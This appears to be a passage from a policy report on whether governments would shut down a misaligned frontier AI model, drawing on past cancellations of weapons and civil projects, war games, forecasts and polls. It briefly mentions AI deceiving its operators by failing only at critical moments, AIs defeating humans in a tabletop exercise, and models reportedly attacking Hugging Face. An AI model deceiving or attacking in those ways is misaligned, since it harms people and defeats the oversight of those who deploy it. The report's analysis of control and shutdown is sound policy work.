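The United States began making biological weapons during the Second World War. By 1945 about 4,000 people worked on them, and the government had put more than $40 million into factories and equipment, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*. Later open-air tests showed that the bombs and sprayers were effective and reliable. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced all biological weapons, limited research to defence, and had the stocks destroyed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says the programme had only just come to fruition after 25 years of effort.

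Pressure to end the programme first came from outside the government. The army's use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism, as had accidents with chemical weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The president's science advisers also wanted to end the programme.

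In the review, National Security Council staff could find very little use for the weapons. Germs might spread beyond the target, and nobody could predict their effects with confidence. They were useless for quick retaliation, because the United States might not notice an attack for some time and its own germs would then need time to make anyone ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) favoured keeping only defensive research.

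Not everyone accepted the evidence. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the full report to the council, includes a footnote that cites test results to argue that the agents could be controllable outside a strategic attack. It also lists reasons to keep the weapons: they might deter an enemy, they cost little, and rebuilding the capability from nothing would take two to three years. Nixon gave up the weapons while officials still disagreed about how controllable they were. The fourth premise implies that such a dispute favours continuing a programme. The dispute made little difference here, because even a controllable germ weapon would have added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal.

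The United States also lost little by giving the weapons up. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of the defence budget, and had only eight aircraft sprayers in its inventory. Nixon even expected to benefit politically. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

Nixon kept chemical weapons, although he decided about them on the same day and from the same review as biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounces their first use but keeps a stockpile for deterrence and retaliation. American intelligence on Soviet chemical weapons was much firmer than on Soviet biological weapons. Analysts believed that in a general nuclear war, about a third of the warheads for Soviet ground-launched tactical missiles would be chemical.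 Chemical weapons also act fast enough to matter in a battle. Both programmes had drawn public criticism, but Nixon gave up only the biological one, which had no clear use and no clearly visible rival.

### The programme Moscow built

Nixon signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but provides no routine inspections. In 1969, American officials had warned that a British draft offered no on-site checks and that the United States could not detect violations on its own.

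The Soviet Union signed the convention and broke it for nearly two decades. Besides five military laboratories, it had close to 50 institutes and factories working on biological weapons under civilian cover, many of them in a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Nuclear blindness* reports that Biopreparat probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years and that the whole system could make hundreds of tons of agent. The West did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

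*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes domestic causes for the Soviet Union's decision to expand its programme, beyond any opening Moscow saw when Washington ended its own. In the late 1960s the Soviet programme was so unproductive that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons far superior, and the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with political backing, had crippled Soviet genetics. Sometime between 1969 and 1972, the leadership decided to build a much bigger programme around genetic engineering. Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted the new techniques for Soviet science and promoted them to the leadership as a source of weapons.

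American behaviour also influenced the Soviet programme, though not in the way Nixon hoped. A secret Soviet decree of 1967 had called for preparations to match the American programme. When that programme ended, Soviet officials suspected a trick. Wampler lists some grounds for this suspicion, including the permission to study offensive methods for defensive purposes. The halt was honest but not quite complete. A Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had violated the ban by keeping a small stock that included 100 grams of anthrax.

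An accident didn't stop the Soviet programme either. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities now had direct evidence that the weapon endangered their own citizens, but they blamed tainted meat and moved production to Kazakhstan.

The United States does not seem to have missed the capability. After the defectors revealed what Moscow had been doing, Washington pressed it to stop and did not rebuild its own programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Throughout, the United States could still have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A state that stopped its best AI model would have a weaker substitute in its older models, which might be inferior to its rival's.

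### The nuclear bomber and the missile shield

The American nuclear-powered bomber programme was easier to give up because the bomber never flew. From 1946 the air force and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to build an aircraft that could stay up for days without refuelling. Engineers ran jet engines from a reactor on the ground. They also tested a working reactor aboard a converted bomber in flight, but ordinary engines powered that aircraft. Shielding heavy enough to protect the crew made a nuclear-powered aircraft hard to design, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material.

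In December 1958, *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The report was false, and President Eisenhower said there was no reliable evidence for it. Supporters of the American programme still cited the supposed Soviet lead when they asked for more money. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, because a militarily useful aircraft still seemed a long way off. By then the United States had long-range missiles, missile submarines and bombers that could refuel in the air, so it had little need for a nuclear-powered bomber.

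Officials had doubts from the start about Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1969) on 5 March, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard said there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead". Nixon announced nine days later that he would go ahead. The army finished one site, in North Dakota, to protect nuclear missiles based nearby.

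The House of Representatives voted on 2 October 1975 to close Safeguard, a US missile defence system that had cost about $6 billion and had become fully operational the day before. A treaty with the Soviet Union limited the site to 100 interceptors, and the Soviets were putting several warheads on each missile, so a large attack could have used up the interceptors. The interceptors also carried nuclear warheads, whose explosions might have blinded the system's own radars. The Soviet Union kept its missile defences, which the treaty permitted, and later modernised them.

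Congress gave up a finished system while a rival still had a version of its own. But the $6 billion was already spent, and closing the site saved the cost of running it. A successful AI model brings in revenue and does work for its government, so stopping it would strain the budget rather than relieve it. The United States could also rely on its missile submarines to deter an attack. Interest in missile defence continued, and in 1983 President Reagan started a far more ambitious research programme.

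### Swedish and South African bombs

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. Its military leaders wanted them in the 1950s because the Soviet Union, just across the Baltic, had them. Much of the necessary spending went into civil reactors that could also have supplied plutonium, so the cost of the weapons work is hard to estimate. Some members of the governing Social Democratic party, especially in its women's organisation, opposed the weapons, and officers came to worry that bombs would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. The government kept postponing a decision. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining research in the early 1970s.

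Swedish leaders gave up the option of building nuclear weapons even though the Soviet Union was close by, but they had not built a bomb. They also had reason to expect that the United States would not let the Soviet Union overrun them, although Sweden was officially neutral. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that it came to want nuclear protection and could get it from allies.

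South Africa went much further, secretly building six bombs and starting a seventh, at a cost of around 800 million rand over some 15 years. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled soon after he took office in 1989, and told the public only in 1993. The programme had been a response to the threat from Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, but by 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The bombs also stood in the way of better relations with the rest of the world. Many observers suspect that the white minority, which was about to lose power, also didn't want its successors to inherit the weapons, though de Klerk's government did not give this as a reason. South Africa has shown no sign of wanting nuclear weapons again.

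### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. That October, a committee of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission considered whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. All eight members present, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, opposed it. Six said nobody should ever build one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to pledge not to build one. They thought outsiders could detect tests by any country that broke the pledge, and that existing atomic bombs were enough for retaliation.

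On 31 January 1950, President Truman met his senior advisers for about seven minutes to discuss the hydrogen bomb. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he ordered the work to continue.

At that point nobody had a workable design, and little money had gone into the project. Truman had almost no stake to protect, so the third premise explains his decision badly. He feared that the Soviets would get the bomb whatever he did, which in formal race models removes most of the benefit of holding back. He may have been right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or weakness. The Americans tested their first full hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955.

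Lee DuBridge, one of the six scientists, was Nixon's science adviser by 1969. He had lost the earlier argument, but Nixon accepted his recommendation to give up biological weapons. Moral revulsion was strong in both cases. In 1969, DuBridge could also tell the president that the country had little use for the weapon.

### A working weapon, an active rival and no substitute

| Programme | Did it work? | Was there a substitute? | Was a rival close? | Was it a danger to its owner? |
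|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, ended 1969 | In tests, though control was disputed | Nuclear weapons | Yes, but its programme was struggling | Yes, through accidents and spreading disease |
| US nuclear aircraft, ended 1961 | No | Missiles, submarines and ordinary bombers | Yes, but the reported lead was false | Yes, through radiation and crashes |
| Safeguard, closed from 1975 | Only against a small attack | Deterrence by US missiles | Yes | Slightly, through nuclear explosions overhead |
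| Swedish bomb, ended around 1970 | Sweden never built one | Conventional forces and probable US help | Yes | Mainly by making Sweden a target |
| South African bombs, ended 1989–91 | Probably, though never tested | None of equal power | No, the threat was receding | Little, apart from diplomatic isolation |
| US hydrogen bomb, continued 1950 | Not yet | Large atomic bombs, in the committee's view | Yes | Mainly through an arms race |

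No state in these cases cancelled a working technology while it faced an active rival and had no substitute. Biological weapons come closest, but the state that gave them up still had a stronger weapon. South Africa had no equal substitute for its nuclear bombs, but it gave them up after the threat it faced had largely receded. The hydrogen bomb, which went ahead, is the closest of these cases to an AI model that would beat a rival's.

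The last column of the table matters most for misalignment. It is partly encouraging, because Nixon's officials treated the lack of control over biological weapons as a reason they were not useful, rather than as a danger to weigh against their usefulness. A defence ministry might see a deceptive model in the same way. But a misaligned model might perform very well for months and fail only on the rare occasion that matters, whereas germs that drift in the wind are unreliable in every attack.

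Officials who want to end a weapons programme have good reason to call the weapon useless, so that judgement is also somewhat suspect. Soviet leaders considered much the same biology a few years later and decided that it justified heavy spending.

### How many programmes did nobody notice?

Five cancellations are too few to show how often states give up dangerous technology, and these were chosen because they were cancellations. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who wrote about the history of technological restraint in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), thinks people undercount such cases partly because they misread them. When historians find an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been workable.

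Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper investigation. They include radiological "death dust", weather weapons, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which was never built. The count alone doesn't show how often states resist dangerous technologies, because that also depends on how many seriously tempted them. 160 cases would be most of 200 such technologies but very few of 10,000. The published examples also include electric cars and French hovertrains, which are weak evidence of whether a state would give up a military lead.

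Nuclear weapons are unusual because researchers can count both the programmes that states abandoned before building a bomb and the arsenals they gave up afterwards. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 national programmes, and finds that they abandoned most of them. Ten states are generally thought to have built their own bombs, and only South Africa has dismantled all of its bombs. These figures cover a single technology, and many of the states that stopped early could rely on an ally's weapons for protection. Still, the difference suggests that a government is much more likely to stop before it has a finished weapon than afterwards. For AI, that would favour acting before or during a training run rather than after the model exists.

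The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test than Maas does. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect it, such as risks to other people. The group has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, according to its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. It collects these cases as part of its work on whether AI development is inevitable. The definition is a good test of whether actors will give up their own gains to protect others, but it excludes cases in which they stopped to protect themselves. Self-preservation is the motive most likely to make a government stop, since a misaligned model would threaten the government that ran it.

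Maas applies this history to AI cautiously. States found it easier to hold back alone when a technology needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI, and that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. Public dislike of AI has grown since Maas wrote in 2022, but the other two conditions look no more favourable. The anthrax programme that Nixon ended had no customers outside the armed forces, and no company could have continued production after the army stopped.

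## Civil technologies cancelled by the states that backed them

Governments have also cancelled civil technologies they had backed mainly for growth and prestige. Companies, workers and politicians fought to keep these projects, as they would fight to keep frontier AI. In most cases, the government had received serious warnings many years before it cancelled the project.

### The American supersonic airliner

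In June 1963, soon after Pan American announced options on six Concordes, President Kennedy said that the United States would build its own supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde the year before, and Kennedy wanted to keep America's lead in long-range aircraft. He told Congress that the project might be stopped or redirected if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft would not be profitable, or if its sonic boom would disturb the public too much. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a history of the project, notes that the research institute behind Kennedy's market estimates had already found "no economic justification" for it.

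All three problems arose. Boeing's movable wing proved too heavy, so the FAA, which ran the project, accepted a 750,000-pound plane instead of the 350,000-pound one Kennedy had specified. The bigger plane would have made a louder sonic boom than the one Kennedy's proposal had compared to close-range thunder. An official told the *New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

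Some proposals for AI depend on setting the conditions for a halt in advance. Kennedy did roughly that, but he left the FAA to judge whether those conditions had been met, and each time Boeing missed a target, the FAA set an easier one.

President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner programme in 1969. An outside panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending it, and most of the government's own reviewers also opposed it. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had advised against the airliner that March. Nixon went ahead in September so that the United States would "continue to lead the world in air transport". In April 1970 DuBridge wrote that he now shared the president's faith in American industry. When a congressman asked about the change, he replied, "I am a soldier". The administration kept Garwin's report secret until long after the debate was over.

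Congress had approved the money by large majorities until 1969. The votes then turned.

| Date | Chamber | For the airliner | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate, on reviving the project | 37 | 58 |

The March figures for the House come from NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*, and those for the last two Senate votes from The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971).

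Noise made the airliner a national issue. In 1964 the FAA had subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, although these booms were weaker than the final design's would have been. William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory at Harvard, spent his evenings sending newspapers maps of the "bang zones" under likely flight paths. Garwin told Congress that one of the new planes would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

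The danger to the atmosphere was much less certain. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that 500 supersonic airliners could greatly increase the water vapour in the stratosphere, warm the Earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Later research eased the concern about water vapour but raised more about nitrogen oxides. Congress stopped the project while scientists were still unsure how dangerous the planes would be, but *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that the main reason was that Congress had better uses for the money. An expert had calculated that the plane would burn about twice as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747.

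Supporters argued that it was foolish to cancel after spending $1 billion, while 26 airlines still held orders for 122 aircraft, according to HistoryNet. The White House warned of a blow to American prestige, according to a news report in the archive Papers Past. Congress cancelled the aircraft anyway, but it voted to compensate the manufacturers and airlines. Later that year it guaranteed loans to Lockheed, a major aircraft maker that was struggling, to keep the company from failing.

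### Why Concorde survived

British ministers had equally clear warnings about Concorde. Owen's *Concorde* (2002), which draws on cabinet papers and the recollections of people involved, reports that the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Selwyn Lloyd, suggested abandoning the project in June 1961, before it had properly begun. In November 1962 R. A. Butler, who had led the cabinet's review, reportedly told his colleagues that they would go ahead and "rue it". Prime Minister Harold Macmillan replied that he would not let President de Gaulle go ahead alone.

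The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) committed Britain and France to share the work, costs and proceeds equally, and its seven short articles gave neither country a way to leave. The aviation minister who negotiated most of it explained the omission by saying that nobody could start something so large with the French on the assumption of stopping. A Foreign Office lawyer heard instead that the French usually backed out. FlightGlobal similarly reports that Macmillan insisted on binding both sides because he doubted that France would keep going.

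In October 1964 Britain's new Labour government announced a review of Concorde, its joint project with France, intending to cancel it. The government's lawyers advised that France could sue at the International Court of Justice, would win, and might receive about £200 million, which was more than the two countries together had expected to spend on developing the aircraft. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, feared that opponents would bring up the £200 million in every later argument about public spending. The government gave in after three months, though Jenkins later heard that the French had been about to give in themselves.

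Ministers looked for a way out every few months for the next decade. In the late 1960s Tony Benn, then technology minister, sought a tacit agreement that the partners could stop if development cost more than £600 million, according to The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*. By March 1974 the estimate was £1,070 million, and Benn told Parliament that sales would recover none of it. Hansard (1974), the official record, gives the government's estimates of the further cost to Britain:

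- stopping at once, including contracts and redundancy payments: £80 million
- finishing the 16 aircraft already approved: £205–245 million

Stopping Concorde would have saved at least £125 million, but only if France did not sue. If Britain had to pay damages of £200 million, the figure given in 1964, carrying on would have been cheaper. That July the British prime minister and the French president agreed to finish the 16 aircraft and build no more. A British official recalled that they reached the agreement in 15 minutes. British Airways and Air France were the only customers, and the two governments eventually let them write off what the planes had cost.

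The treaty probably explains why Britain backed down in 1964, but it only partly explains what happened in 1974. By then British and French officials had agreed that the market had virtually disappeared, which would have let the two governments end the project together, but the French government did not want to. Concorde had also been flying for five years and supported up to 21,000 jobs, 9,000 of them in Bristol, where Benn was an MP. Boeing, by contrast, had not finished even a prototype when Congress stopped the American airliner. Secrecy also protected Concorde. Parliament did not see the government's forecasts until Benn published them, while members of Congress had been able since 1969 to read the unfavourable reports of the American government's own reviewers, though not Garwin's.

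### Germany's exit from nuclear power

The German case is closer to AI in one respect, because companies owned the reactors and profited from them. The state had promoted nuclear power since the 1950s, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 included that promotion among its purposes. After Chernobyl in 1986, the government rejected a phase-out and created an environment ministry instead, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The end of nuclear power* (2011).

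The policy changed after the Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998. They reached an agreement with the power companies in 2001 and put it into law in April 2002. Each plant could produce a fixed amount of electricity, equivalent to a working life of about 32 years, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants* by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government gave the older plants another eight years and the newer ones 14.

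The Fukushima accident happened three months later. Within days Merkel ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid for a three-month safety review. That summer parliament cancelled the extensions and set a closing date for every plant. The last three were due to shut at the end of 2022, but after Russia cut gas supplies, parliament let them run until 15 April 2023.

Merkel's reversal is strong evidence that a government can abandon a technology it has just promoted. Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. Merkel said that the accident had changed her view of the remaining risk, though her party also faced an election two weeks later in Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 58 years. It lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens.

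Power companies challenged the 2011 law, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The court held that parliament may respond to an event that changes only public awareness of a risk, even if the event reveals no new danger. If other courts applied this reasoning to AI, a government would not need to prove that a model was misaligned before restricting it. But the court also held that the state owed something to companies that had invested because of the 2010 extension, and to two that could no longer use their full allowances from 2002. A government that encourages investment and then reverses its policy may therefore have to compensate investors.

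Germany's legal dispute over its nuclear phase-out ended in March 2021, when the government agreed to pay four energy companies €2.4 billion (Clean Energy Wire, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros*), or about €29 per person in Germany. The Swedish state company Vattenfall received €1.42 billion (DW, *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*). It had reportedly sought nearly €4.7 billion through international arbitration, which was open to it as a foreign investor (Greentech Media, *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes*).

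Germans still argue about whether the nuclear exit made them safer. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the electricity lost after 2011, and that deaths from air pollution made up most of the resulting social cost. Supporters answer that renewable power has since grown a great deal and that the country no longer risks a meltdown or adds to its nuclear waste. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but his coalition did not agree to reopen any plants.

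### A particle collider and peaceful nuclear explosions

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, where physicists would collide protons at higher energies than anywhere else. In 1988, a year after President Reagan approved it, the Congressional Budget Office warned that it might run over budget. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $10 billion. In 1993 President Clinton told Congress that giving up the collider would compromise American leadership in basic science. That October the House voted 282 to 143 against it, and Congress ended the project after spending about $2 billion. The United States gave up its lead to allies who welcomed American physicists. The European laboratory CERN went on to build the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

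Project Plowshare was the Atomic Energy Commission's attempt to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, such as digging harbours and freeing natural gas from rock. By 1961 biologists under contract to the commission had warned that fallout from a planned harbour in Alaska could reach local people through the caribou they ate. The commission shelved the harbour but continued the programme. Later explosions in New Mexico and Colorado freed some gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no company sold it. In 1974 Colorado's voters decided that any further nuclear explosion in the state would need their approval. The programme ended in 1977. The Soviet Union continued its own version until 1988, with more than 100 explosions in all, but the United States did not restart Plowshare to keep up.

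### From warning to cancellation

Times in the table run from when an official or a government-funded study first advised against the project or pointed out a serious problem. For Germany, they run from Chernobyl, which is easier to date than the first official doubts.

| Project | Warning | End | Years | What broke its support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supersonic airliner | 1963 | 1971 | 8 | Voters and cost |
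| Concorde | 1961 | Never cancelled, but capped at 16 aircraft in 1974 | 13 to the cap | Lack of customers |
| German nuclear power | 1986 | Exit law in 2002, last closures in 2023 | 16 to the law, 37 to the closures | A change of government, then an accident |
| Super Collider | 1988 | 1993 | 5 | Cost |
| Project Plowshare | 1961 | 1977 | 16 | Unsaleable gas and voters |

The fastest of these cancellations took five years, while a lead in AI may last only months. If support for an AI project broke down as slowly, the government would have deployed several generations of models before it stopped. A temporary halt can be much quicker, as Merkel showed in March 2011, but German officials already supervised every reactor by law. The United States has no comparable law for AI models.

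Congress ended the supersonic airliner and the collider against the wishes of two presidents and the departments in charge of the projects. It could do so because both projects needed new public money every year, and either chamber could refuse it. AI developers mostly spend private money, so to stop one of them, both chambers would have to pass a ban, which the president could veto. Congress would therefore find it much harder to stop a frontier model than the airliner, even with the same number of votes.

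Critics of the American projects could also argue that the technology was unprofitable, an argument that critics of AI lack. British manufacturers would not put their own money into Concorde in 1962, whereas investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Germany did close profitable nuclear plants, but it could replace their electricity with coal, renewables and imports. A government that halted the best AI model in the world could not buy an equally good one elsewhere.

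None of these governments gave up a military advantage either. Nixon's reviewers pointed out that the armed forces already had supersonic technology, and the Soviet airliner that flew before Concorde posed no military threat. The United States let rivals go ahead in three of these fields and lost mainly prestige. Fear of losing prestige therefore seems a fairly weak obstacle to stopping, much weaker than fear of a rival's army would be.

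Concorde also suggests how states might hold each other to an agreement to stop frontier AI training. Britain kept building an aircraft it did not want partly because a court could have made it pay for withdrawing. A treaty to stop training would need a penalty at least as credible. Neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the treaty would have to give a court jurisdiction over disputes about it or rely on some other threat.

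## War games, forecasts and public opinion

No government is known to have faced a choice between switching off a misaligned model and using it to get ahead of a rival, but people have rehearsed similar choices in war games and bet on how governments will behave. In polls, most Americans say they want AI development to slow down.

### What players do in a simulated race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Its teams, usually four, represent leading technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. They compete for researchers, chips and data, while a moderator works out the consequences of their choices. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour the American team had blocked all chip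 exports to China, and the moderator warned that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

The teams generally end up racing. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that companies stress safety to governments but often give it a low priority internally. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. This fits the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance. But players who order an air strike face no real consequences, and China has so far responded to the actual American lead with subsidies and domestic chips.

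These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games rather than a count of decisions, so they cannot show how often a government team slowed down after a warning.

### RAND's crisis exercises

The research organisation RAND runs shorter exercises, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing an AI crisis, usually playing the president's senior security advisers. Halfway through, they learn that the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

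*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a race scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American work. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Many players suggested investing in the companies and relaxing energy rules, and some considered giving them classified data. The company's request, which was part of the scenario, prompted players to discuss what help to give.

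Players were more willing to order shutdowns when AI had already killed people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI agents were responsible, players thought the United States would have to cooperate with China at once to contain them. In every run, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could.

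This is an encouraging sign for cooperation, but by the second half of the exercise the players knew for certain that AI was out of control, and the argument from the four premises already allows for a halt when the evidence is overwhelming. The exercise also had no Chinese team, so nobody could refuse the Americans' offer to cooperate.

A disaster does not always make war-game players want to restrict AI models. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 people about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Players still debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups that might misuse them, and their top priority was better outbreak surveillance. Real governments reacted similarly to COVID, leaving gain-of-function research legal.

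### When officials had to act against a national champion

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the third premise. In each of three countries, Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has funded and publicly supported FlowGPT's developer.

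Moving against the developer would have meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset. This was one of the main topics of discussion in all three countries. The officials had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis at all, and afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as one.

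In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would then have done little to stop the criminals. In the illustrative rule for halting, p′, the risk that remains after a halt, would then be close to p.

The exercise shows that officials recognise the downsides of acting against a company they have sponsored. It cannot show how much these downsides would affect a real decision, because the designers wrote the sponsorship into the scenario, where officials could hardly ignore it. The officials also saw an advantage in public money, because a government could use funding and contracts to make a developer share more information.

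The American government showed no such hesitation over Fable 5 in June 2026. One explanation, based on the third premise, is that Washington had no comparable stake in the model. Another is that the Commerce Department could act alone under export-control law, while the European players had to agree as a cabinet.

### Why a game is not a rehearsal of the real decision

Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs were current or former government officials, and one run had a single official among 12 players. Players in a two-hour exercise don't have to call a company's chief executive afterwards or explain falling share prices to voters, so they may find restraint easier than a real cabinet would. Because nobody dies in the exercise, they may also find aggression easier.

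The designers' assumptions can largely decide the outcome of a war game. In one run of an AI Futures tabletop exercise, the American government took the danger very seriously and led an international pause, and humans kept control. In another, China, which had much less leverage than the United States, had that attitude instead, while the other players acted much as people expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. These two runs suggest that it matters a great deal whether the country with the most power over AI wants to stop, but the organisers had chosen that country's attitude before play began.

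Girven says the purpose of RAND's exercises is preparedness, not prediction. They are a good way to learn what officials would need, such as independent testers, but a poor way to estimate the chance of a halt.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts give low odds of restraints on frontier AI. A collection of market forecasts from February 2025, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, included a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. Later that year, the 72 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028.

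A government takeover seemed more likely. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of one before 2029 at 20%, though that question allowed an extra year. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the military threat from China as a reason to expect more state involvement, since it may compel Washington to launch its own project. The government had led 57% of the past projects the paper examined on technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of past AI developments.

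The ban on Fable 5 showed a weakness in forecasting questions about formal powers. Officials had something close to a veto in practice but not in law, so a forecaster could be right about the law and still be surprised by what the government did.

Forecasts about companies have a mixed record. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of the three would announce a pause, for safety reasons, in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. None did. In June 2026 a betting market listed on Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gave a 13% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or xAI would pause any research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027. Within weeks, OpenAI paused new training for a fortnight after its models attacked Hugging Face,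 which on a plain reading of the market's rules counts as such a pause.

The two questions differ mainly in how large a pause they require. A short pause by one company after an accident is far more likely than a halt to all large training runs, and forecasts of one are a poor guide to the other.

Betting markets also reacted to the Fable 5 ban. In early July 2026, the price on Orrery's market *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* implied a 44% chance. No second removal was publicly known by early December, but that is only slight evidence of a bad forecast, since an event with a 44% chance is more likely not to happen. The market was also tiny, with about $6,000 available for trading, so a single trader could have moved the price.

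Even a perfect record on rare events is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose forecasters give a 5% chance to each of five unrelated government halts, and none happens. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of seeing no halts would be 77%. If the true chance of each halt were 20%, it would still be about a third. The low forecasts are therefore useful mainly as a summary of informed opinion, and the forecasters had no past halts of frontier AI to learn from.

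### How much public worry is worth at an election

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. A month earlier, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If politicians did what most voters preferred, the United States would be looking for ways to slow AI development.

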